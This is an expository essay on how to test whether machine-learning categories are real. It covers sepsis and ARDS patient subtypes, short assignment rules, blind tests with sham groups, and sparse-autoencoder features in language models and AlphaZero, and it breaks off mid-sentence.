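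The result is also weak evidence about groups found by machine learning. ImmunoSep started with a drug's mechanism and used a marker that should reveal who needs the drug. Latent class analysis finds whichever combination of the available hospital measurements best separates patients, and that combination may have nothing to do with how a drug works. The ARDS subtypes might still predict how patients respond to the PANTHER drugs, because inflammatory proteins contribute heavily to the subtypes and both drugs reduce inflammation.

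Even then, a single protein might predict the response to treatment as well as the subtype does. PANTHER's American arm assigns patients to subtypes using blood bicarbonate and two proteins, interleukin-6 and a receptor for tumour necrosis factor. Its investigators could therefore test whether each drug's benefit depends on the subtype or simply rises with interleukin-6. In a similar comparison in diabetes, plain measurements did better than the groups.

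## What experts need to understand before they use a category

The American PANTHER trial labels its patients with a formula that uses only bicarbonate and two proteins. A doctor could apply it correctly without knowing what else hyperinflammatory patients have in common, or why they differ from the rest. People who ask for an "interpretable" category may want a rule for assigning patients, a description of what the members share, or an explanation of why they belong together, and a category can have one of these without the other two.

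### A rule for assigning patients

K-means assigns each case to the cluster with the nearest centroid. Assigning a patient to one of the four SENECA sepsis groups this way takes 29 measurements, and many patients never have all the tests, so researchers have looked for rules that need fewer measurements.

*Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis*, a Dutch-led study, first applied the original groups to about 52,000 intensive-care patients. The patients came from a Dutch research cohort (2,449 patients), its continuation (2,445), the Dutch national intensive-care registry (28,621) and an American hospital database (18,661).

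| Patients | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SENECA cases | 33% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| Three Dutch cohorts | 2–6% | 1–5% | 49–65% | 26–48% |
| American database | 25% | 24% | 27% | 25% |

The Dutch cohorts may have had so few α patients because they came from intensive care, where patients are sicker than most people who arrive at a hospital with sepsis. But the American patients were in intensive care too, so the two countries may differ in whom they admit to it. When the team clustered one Dutch cohort and the American patients from scratch, the new groups overlapped moderately with the original ones.

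The team then built small models to predict a patient's group. The model for all four groups gave 62.2% of patients the same label as the full method. That is better than labelling every patient α, which would have been right for 33% of the original cases, but the model still mislabelled more than a third of patients.

A model that only separated δ patients from everyone else did better. It used lactate, bicarbonate and the liver enzyme AST, and its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93 in the Dutch cohort and 0.86 in the American one. The AUC is the same measure as the C-statistic in the diabetes comparisons. An AUC of 0.86 means that when one δ patient is paired with one other patient, the model scores the δ patient higher in 86% of pairs.

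The model's accuracy was 85.5% in the Dutch cohort and 82.9% in the American one. The American figure is less impressive than it looks because only 25% of those patients were δ, so a rule that never labelled anyone δ would have been right 75% of the time.

### How a shorter rule changes the category

Members of the original SENECA team tried even simpler rules. *The use of logic for machine learning models in sepsis* (Lavage, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives one that a doctor could memorise. A patient counts as δ if AST is at least 50 units per litre and either lactate is at least 2.2 millimoles per litre or troponin, a sign of heart damage, is at least 0.11 nanograms per millilitre.

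The rule's sensitivity was 0.94, so it caught 94% of δ patients. Its specificity was 0.61, so it correctly excluded 61% of the others. Applied to the 43,086 cases in the team's test data, those rates give roughly these numbers:

| | δ by the full method | Other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the short rule | 5,600 | 14,500 | 20,100 |
| Does not meet it | 400 | 22,600 | 23,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 37,100 | 43,100 |

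The full method puts 14% of patients in δ, and the short rule puts 47% there. Only 28% of the patients who meet the short rule are in δ under the full method. A hospital that used the short rule would be working with a different category under the same name, and it could not assume that the published death rates or protein levels still applied.

Evidence about treatment would carry over just as badly. If mislabelled patients respond to a drug as others in their true group do, the short rule would shrink the apparent difference in response between δ patients and the rest to about a quarter of its true size, according to the formula for labelling errors. A trial using the rule would need about seven times as many patients to detect the difference, even after allowing for the rule's more even split of patients.

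A longer, six-variable rule had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.77, but most of the patients it labelled δ would still belong to other groups. Regression models that used all 29 variables reached an AUC of 0.96, which is unsurprising because the full method calculates the δ label from the same variables.

Two short rules can both match the original category well but classify a new kind of patient differently. *Parsimonious Subphenotyping Algorithms Perform Differently in Patients With Sepsis and Hematologic Malignancy* (Ronner, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) examined two formulas for the hyperinflammatory subtype. One uses the same three measurements as PANTHER's American arm, and the other replaces interleukin-6 with interleukin-8. In earlier work, their AUCs against the latent class labels were 0.94 and 0.95.

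The team applied both formulas to 930 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 235 of whom had blood cancer. The interleukin-8 formula labelled 58% of the patients with blood cancer hyperinflammatory and the interleukin-6 formula labelled 32%, so the choice of formula changed the subtype of at least a quarter of them. Patients with blood cancer had a median interleukin-8 level nearly five times that of patients without cancer. The trials in which researchers found the subtypes had excluded people with bone marrow transplants and probably included few cancer patients, so researchers had not encountered this problem with either formula before.

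In patients with blood cancer, the interleukin-6 label was no longer clearly associated with death (hazard ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.51), while the interleukin-8 label still was (1.48, 1.08 to 2.05). The intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that one formula is better, but much stronger evidence that a hospital needs to check a formula on the kinds of patients it treats.

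A rule can also accurately assign cases to a category that is hardly worth using. *Machine-learning phenotyping and exploratory medication-outcome associations in heart failure* describes three groups of intensive-care patients that a classifier could identify well. But the groups overlapped substantially, and their death rates did not differ significantly in either of the other two cohorts.

In *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell (2024) asks researchers to show that simple features can't easily predict cluster membership. If simple features can predict it, doctors might as well use those features instead. Harrell would therefore be suspicious of any subtype that doctors can assign with a very short rule. But hospitals can only use categories they can assign, so short rules help them. Researchers can address both concerns by treating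 a short rule as a new category and testing it directly, including by comparing it with the plain measurements it uses.

### A description of what the members share

Doctors also need to know what a group's members are like, partly so they can notice a patient who doesn't fit. Researchers usually give clinicians a table of averages and ask whether it makes sense. *Identification, explanation and clinical evaluation of hospital patient subtypes* (Werner, Clark and colleagues, 2023) went further and compared clinicians' descriptions with automatically generated ones.

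They used 95,825 admissions to the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a large British teaching hospital, and clustered them by six vital signs from the first 24 hours. The algorithm found five groups:

| Group | Admissions | Average oxygen saturation (standard deviation) | Limited consciousness | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 453 | 95.7% (3.1) | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 8,713 | 100% (0.02) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 61,022 | 95.5% (2.0) | 0.1% | 4% |
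| 3 | 10,080 | 99% (0) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 15,557 | 98% (0.09) | 0.03% | 1% |

For the automatic explanations, the team generated 25,000 artificial patients per group and fitted a decision tree to find which vital signs determined membership. Consciousness mattered most for group 0, while oxygen saturation almost entirely determined membership in the other four groups.

Separately, two clinicians from the study team looked up the hospital records of ten randomly chosen patients from each group. They also picked out limited consciousness in group 0 and oxygen saturation in the rest. They noticed more infection and respiratory disease in group 2, and few existing medical conditions in group 4. In every group except group 1, which they called heterogeneous, they found patients who didn't match the general pattern.

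The clinicians and the decision trees agreed because both had described the groups correctly. That description is a good reason to doubt groups 1, 3 and 4. They are essentially patients with oxygen readings of 100, 99 and 98%, but hospital finger sensors are typically accurate only to within two or three percentage points.

The team's data preparation probably helped create these groups. Before clustering, the team applied the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to the oxygen readings. If $p$ is the saturation as a proportion, this makes the step from 98% to 99% three times as large as the step from 95% to 96%. Readings are whole numbers, so the stretched scale leaves wide gaps between readings near the top, and an algorithm that groups points by density will find a dense region at each number.

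Ten patients per group were also too few. Only one of the ten from group 0 had died, and the clinicians thought group 2 had the highest mortality. In the full data, group 0's death rate was five times that of group 2. After reading a draft of the paper, the clinicians pointed out that the choice of sample patients had strongly affected what they saw as characteristic of a group.

The later journal version, *Explainable hierarchical clustering for patient subtyping and risk prediction* (2023), used a different clustering method and trained a separate prediction model for each subtype. Its preliminary results suggested that these models could predict deterioration better than the standard British warning score. But models trained on a hospital's own data will often beat a fixed national score. Showing that the subtypes helped would require the separate models to beat a single model trained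 on all the patients.

An accurate average can still describe individual members poorly. To check how alike the members are, Harrell suggests that more than four-fifths of patients should lie close to their own cluster's centre, meaning within about a fifth of the median distance between pairs of centres. The six patients in the worked example of k-means pass, because the centres are 7.8 apart and everyone is within 1.5 of one. A single bell curve cut in two at its mean fails badly, with only 37% of patients close enough. The standard is strict, since even two bell curves with centres six standard deviations apart, which hardly overlap, would narrowly fail with 77%.

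Harrell prefers to report each patient's distance from the centre of every group, or the probability of belonging to each group, because a single label is misleading for borderline patients.

### An account of why they belong together

Clinicians may be unable to describe the groups at all. In *Identification of complex metabolic states in critically injured patients*, researchers showed four experienced intensive-care doctors and surgeons the average measurements for each machine-made group. None could say which groups were sick or well, or which patients had received enough fluid. The researchers concluded that clustering had found meaningful patterns that doctors could not have seen without it.

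Clinicians' bewilderment isn't evidence for these groups, because arbitrary groups would baffle them just as much. The Bristol researchers treated clinicians' agreement as support for their groups, whereas here the researchers treated bewilderment that way. If both reactions count in a category's favour, asking clinicians can't test it.

An explanation of why patients belong together has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if several ways of subtyping sepsis reflected the same underlying biology, they should group many of the same patients together. *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis* compared four published schemes in 522 critically ill patients. One used hospital records, one used blood proteins and two used gene activity, and they did not identify comparable groups of patients. Each scheme could still reflect some real process, but a researcher who explains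 the δ subtype using the biology of the hyperinflammatory subtype can't assume that the two contain the same patients.

Plausible explanations are easy to produce after the fact, as with the solubility of the two statins. High lactate and liver damage in a group of patients suggest poor blood flow to the organs. If the liver tests had been normal, someone could have explained the group just as reasonably as having early shock that had not yet affected the liver.

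Experiments suggest that people who use algorithms often accept explanations too readily. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Aaron Springer and others asked people to write about their emotions while a program appeared to rate how positive the writing was. The ratings were random, yet many users came to trust them and found reasons why they fitted. Malin Eiband and others (2019) gave 30 people a diet recommender with real explanations, uninformative ones, or none. People trusted the recommender about as much with uninformative explanations as with real ones, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

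Sarah Jabbour and others (2023) tested 457 American clinicians on a task much closer to subtyping. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they received advice from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in people because they were 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significantly smaller drop.

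These experiments concern advice about individual cases, and none asked experts to judge a new category. Experts who evaluate subtypes usually have more time and may be more sceptical. But they have no correct answer to learn from, and the people who ask them often hope they will endorse the subtypes.

### A blind test with sham groups

Researchers could measure how much an expert's approval is worth by mixing real groups with sham ones:

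1. Give each measurement a random weight, score every patient with those weights, and cut the scores into groups of the same sizes as the real ones.
2. Make one further set of sham groups by dividing patients by severity alone.
3. Give clinicians the same material for real and sham groups, such as a table of averages and a few dozen patient records, without telling them which is which.
4. Ask them to describe each group, rate how plausible it is as a kind of illness, and then use their own descriptions to sort patients they have not seen.

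The sham groups consist of real patients and differ from each other, so clinicians will find something to say about them. If clinicians rate the sham groups as plausible as the real ones, their approval is no evidence for the real groups. Suppose 20 clinicians each see the real groups and a different sham set, and choose the one that looks more like a set of illnesses. If they were all guessing, the chance that 15 or more would pick the real groups is only about 2%.

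The comparison with severity groups matters most, because clinicians readily recognise sicker patients. If they find a proposed subtype no more convincing than a group defined by severity, it does not justify a new name. The test is limited because clinicians may prefer the algorithm's groups when it has only divided a continuum along the dimension they know best, and may reject a real group because they saw nothing like it in their training.

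It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on patient subtypes. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and others ran a similar test on programs that sort words into topics. They showed people five words from one topic plus an intruder and asked them to find the intruder, which is easy only if the other five belong together. Programs with better scores on a standard statistical measure sometimes produced topics that made less sense to people. A medical version could use five patients from one group and an intruder from another.

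### Whether doctors need to understand a category at all

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Theories of disease are also often incomplete or wrong. Doctors once had a plausible reason to give certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. London would therefore rather have a system carefully shown to be accurate than a less accurate one that people can explain.

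The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached a different conclusion the same year, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objected mainly to adding an explanation to a model that nobody can follow. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong without users being able to tell when. She argued that for data with meaningful variables, a model simple enough to understand is often just as accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

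Later replies showed a similar disagreement. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods can't reassure anyone about a decision for an individual patient, and recommended thorough validation instead. Like Rudin, they distrust added explanations, but their alternative is closer to London's. Recent writing on subtypes is closer to Rudin's view. In 2026, Lavage and colleagues were motivated by the concern that complex models may be poorly suited to bedside use, though they did not measure whether anyone understood their rules better. Harrell counts clinical interpretability among the final tests of a cluster, alongside a randomised trial.

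A fair test of Rudin's claim would compare how well the full sepsis models and the three-variable rule predict something outside the clustering, such as who benefits from a drug. The drop in AUC from 0.96 for the full models to 0.77 for the rule isn't a fair test, because the models were predicting a label made from the full set of variables.

London's argument is strong for treatments backed by good trials, but few subtypes have been tested in one. A clustering has no correct answers to check it against, so calling it accurate has to mean that sorting patients by it improves their outcomes. Until a trial has shown that it does, experts can't defend a subtype by pointing out that we don't know how lithium works either.

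Doctors would still need a description of the category even after a successful trial. If they know that the formula for the label "hyperinflammatory" depends on interleukin-8, and that patients with blood cancer often have high levels of it, they have a reason to question the label for such a patient that the word alone wouldn't give them. They can more easily do without an explanation of the cause, at least while the patients, tests and treatments stay close to those in the trial.

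### Two proposals for better practice

*Good things come in threes* (Lisik, De Kok and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for judging whether machine-made groups are useful in the clinic: clinical relevance, stability and generalisability, and ease of identification. Ease of identification corresponds to a rule for assigning patients to groups. A subtype that needs an expensive protein test might therefore do well on the first two criteria and still be impractical.

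*Capturing clinical heterogeneity* (Long, 4 December 2026) proposes a five-layer framework for validation, a ten-stage workflow, and a reporting standard called CREST (Clustering Reporting and Evaluation Standard). Long works at IQVIA, which sells health data and research services. The paper pays particular attention to insurance claims and hospital records, where the groups an algorithm finds can reflect how an organisation collected its data, or unequal access to care, more than differences in illness. For instance, people who rarely see a doctor have short records, and an algorithm could mistake them for a healthy subtype.

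The Maastricht framework is mainly for judging whether a group is worth using, while CREST mainly covers what a paper should disclose. Disclosure makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't make a result correct. Dinga and colleagues could expose the problem with the depression biotypes because they knew the original procedure well enough to repeat it.

CREST is also one author's proposal, and Long calls it an "initial reporting scaffold". In *Protocol for development of a checklist and guideline for transparent reporting*, Lisik, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe a broader effort that was already under way. They planned to recruit 160 researchers from many fields to vote on each item of a checklist called TRoCA, and expected to finish by the end of January 2026. They cite evidence that such guidelines improve reporting, but also that researchers often don't follow them.

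Nobody has yet shown that following the Maastricht framework or CREST produces subtypes that recur more often, or that help patients. The SENECA study might have scored well on many of their criteria. Its groups had clear clinical differences, passed several stability checks and came with published centroids, yet clustering European patients from scratch reproduced them only partly. Researchers could test both proposals on studies like this one, whose subtypes have since been retested. Raters unaware of the later results would score the original papers, and the scores would be useful if they predicted which subtypes held up.

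## Applying the same tests to concepts inside AI models

Researchers who study AI models also search for categories without knowing the right answers in advance. They analyze the numbers a model computes as it runs, looking for the concepts it uses. For example, a language model might have an internal signal for French text or legal language. Nobody programmed these signals, so researchers have no list to check their results against.

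### How researchers extract features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Many units in the network respond to several unrelated concepts, although researchers first hoped that each unit would stand for a single concept.

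Most current methods look for directions instead. For example, French text might raise some of the numbers and lower others, always in the same proportions. A direction that researchers propose as one of the model's concepts is called a feature. A list of 2,304 numbers allows far more than 2,304 nearly perpendicular directions, so according to the superposition hypothesis, a model could represent a huge number of concepts as long as only a few are active at once.

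A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for these directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations:

$$z=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers for one token, and $z$ holds the strength of each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, or in some versions keeps only the largest few, so most features are off at any moment. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the list rebuilt from the active features. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

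$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the model's activity consists of two numbers, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity (3, 4) exactly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total strength of 7, or by using the third alone at strength 5. Training favours the third direction because the lower total strength gives a lower penalty, even if the model itself uses the first two.

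After training, people or language models name the features. In a typical automated version, one language model reads about 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". Another model uses the description to guess which of 100 other passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

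The procedure has much in common with clustering. The analyst chooses the number of features, training starts from random values, and the autoencoder returns features whether or not they correspond to concepts in the model. People then name the features and, as with clusters, may find a plausible name for an arbitrary group. The main difference is that a token can activate many features at once, whereas k-means puts each patient in exactly one group.

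### Features from models that have learned nothing

A network with random weights can serve as a null model, because any features found in it can't be concepts it learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this null model to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe and test them.

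The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. The team also ran a control in which the trained model received new random numbers every time a word appeared, so the numbers for "Paris" were different each time. That control scored close to chance.

The control suggests why the random networks did so well. Even a random network receives the same numbers each time "Paris" appears in the text. If its input is a combination of a few directions, $x=Ds$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)s$, which combines a few new directions with the same coefficients. An autoencoder can therefore find a clear "Paris" feature in a network that has learned nothing about Paris, because the feature can come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

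The best reply comes from Heap and colleagues themselves. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $i$. A feature that responds only to "Paris" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers contain more abstract concepts. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Training therefore does change the features, but the usual scores miss the change. The team calls the measure preliminary, and it is a rough one, since a feature that responds to eight unrelated tokens would also score 3.

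In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders can recover concepts that researchers already know. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

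The team then made some directions much more common than others, which is closer to real language. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common directions. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activity fairly well with the wrong features. The artificial concepts occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones, but the team argues that a more realistic test would be harder.

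Korznikov and colleagues used real activity from Gemma 2 2B to compare normal autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. The restricted versions did almost as well at rebuilding the activity (0.79, against 0.85 for normal training), on the description test (0.87 against 0.90), and at detecting known concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72).

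However, features kept "close to random" could still learn a lot. Each feature's cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A feature can obey that rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its starting direction. By comparison, among 73,728 directions drawn uniformly at random, as many as these autoencoders have features, the best match to a given concept would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. When the team fixed the directions completely, the rebuilding score fell to 0.58, so that score does distinguish learned directions from random ones. The concept-detection score did not fall, probably because, with so many features, some will track almost any concept.

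Korznikov and colleagues reasonably present their results as criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. This criticism puts many published features in the same position as patient subtypes that nobody has compared with null data.

### Features from a second training run

Medical researchers test whether a category replicates in new patients. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran an easier test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting values. This is like rerunning k-means on the same patients from different starting centres.

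Researchers trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of a small Pythia model. Features have no fixed order, so the team used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

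Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. When the team trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

The shared features are very unlikely to be coincidences. The small model's activity is a list of 768 numbers, and the best match to a given direction among 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. A similarity of 0.7 therefore means that both runs found the same thing, though it could be a property of the text rather than a concept the model learned.

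The other features are harder to interpret. Many had accurate descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.87. The model may have a large stock of real concepts, with each run finding a different sample. In that case, the share of features unique to one run should fall towards zero as researchers add runs. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their data better, though nine runs are few for such a forecast. Alternatively, there may be many equally good ways to divide the model's activity, just as k-means can cut a round cloud of patients at any angle.

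The strongest reply is that the instability depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in both runs. They used smaller autoencoders that penalise total activity, while the less stable type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older type is more stable, and that longer training helps. But more stable features are not necessarily more accurate, since TopK was the best at recovering the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

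More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### How many features to ask for

Nobody knows how many concepts a model has, so analysts must choose the number of features, just as they choose k in k-means. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find all the concepts. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

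Researchers moved features one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in the smaller one's reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature had added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rose, the feature had duplicated information that the smaller autoencoder already covered. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error. The larger autoencoders contained many features of both kinds, so the smaller ones were missing some information, and the larger ones represented some of the shared information differently.

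Some features in the larger autoencoder were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller one, and others combined several of its features. Leask and colleagues illustrate combined features with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and would need only the one for "blue square". The penalty on activity favours the nine combinations, as it favoured the single direction in the example with (3, 4), even though the model has only six concepts.

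The team then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to see whether the features had parts. A feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Large autoencoders therefore do not simply find the smallest units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, much as Zachar's practical kinds depend on a purpose.

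The Einstein feature could still be real, just as water is a real substance even though it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. A model that can tell Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German scientist, must represent something more than those three labels. The finding undermines the claim that there is one correct list of features, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses any particular feature.

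One response is the "Matryoshka" design, proposed by Bart Bussmann and others, including some of the same researchers. It trains feature sets of several sizes together, so that a small set of broad features sits inside larger sets of narrow ones. But it was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the directions in the artificial test where some directions were more common than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden mixed meanings and redundancy among features.

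### Whether features help with a task

A feature could be useful even if another training run would not find it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are useful for probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property of a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a model's activity. They collected 113 datasets and compared classifiers that used features with five standard methods that used the raw activity, mostly from Gemma 2 9B.

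The team used separate validation data to choose one method for each dataset and tested only that method, so that neither side benefited from having more attempts. They did this twice, with and without feature-based classifiers. When these classifiers were available, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average accuracy fell slightly. They also didn't help on average when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. In separate comparisons, feature-based classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

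One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The feature responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, so its obvious name was wrong despite its high score in English.

The most promising result came from a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers took a vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences, and it differed from a quarter of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. This was probably because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels, while researchers had used the labels only to select the feature. But both had about the same accuracy over all the sentences,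 so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset had errors.

Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for features on one dataset, and Jack Gallifant and others found an advantage on safety-related tasks. Both used activity from every token in a passage, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used every token for the features alone, the features outperformed the standard methods on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. When they gave the standard methods an equally good way to use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

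As with the diabetes groups, the plain measurements are likely to do better, because an autoencoder calculates its features from the model's activity and adds no information. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might give only a small advantage in such a test.

Probing requires researchers to know what they are looking for. Kenny Peng and others argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts researchers don't already know. This is probably the best defence of sparse autoencoders, because no labelled dataset exists for a concept that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, the usual scores can't show whether they work for this purpose, which is their most valuable one.

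### Changing a feature and watching the model

AI researchers have one test that medicine mostly lacks. They can change a feature inside a model, leave everything else the same, and run the model again. If $d_j$ is the feature's direction, they replace the activity $x$ with

$$x'=x+c\,d_j,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the change. A doctor can give a drug that acts on a known mechanism, but can't make a patient 20% more hyperinflammatory and see what happens.

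In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began describing itself as the bridge. This is much better evidence than a list of passages that mention the bridge, because it shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. But a change that large does not necessarily show what the feature does in ordinary use.

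A more careful test also checks for side effects. The RAVEL benchmark, for example, takes the model's activity for "Paris" and replaces some of its feature values with those for "Tokyo". The aim is to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer about the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the first answer and at preserving the second.

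Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on their restricted autoencoders. Normal features scored 0.72, and those held near random directions scored 0.73. Completely fixed random directions did worse but were still useful, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62.

Imprecise features can do well on editing tests because changing a feature also moves the model's activity along every direction the feature overlaps with. Suppose a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept the model uses. A push of 10 units along the feature moves the activity 6 units along the concept and 8 units in other directions. If those other directions have little effect on the model's output, the edit will appear to change only the concept. RAVEL also learns which features to swap, so a high score may reflect a well-chosen combination rather than the accuracy of any one feature.

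An intervention can show that a direction influences a behaviour, at least in the contexts and at the strengths tested. It can't show that the feature's name is right, or that the direction functions as a single concept in the model. Researchers can strengthen the test by keeping changes within the feature's normal range, turning the feature down as well as up, and comparing the result with equally large changes in other directions. They can also write down beforehand what they expect to happen if the name is right, for instance that a "living room" feature should have the same effect in French.

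### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Another possible test is whether a concept can teach experts something. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found such concepts harder to detect in the deeper layers of another strong chess network. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people did not have.

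They did not use a sparse autoencoder. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position the team could compare the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top z_t^{+}\ge v^\top z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

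Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected continuations, and minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. As written, an all-zero direction would satisfy every condition, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. The team used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

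Many of the resulting directions applied to only one position or represented known ideas, so the team filtered them in two ways. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

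The second filter tested for novelty. The team collected the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. The novelty score is

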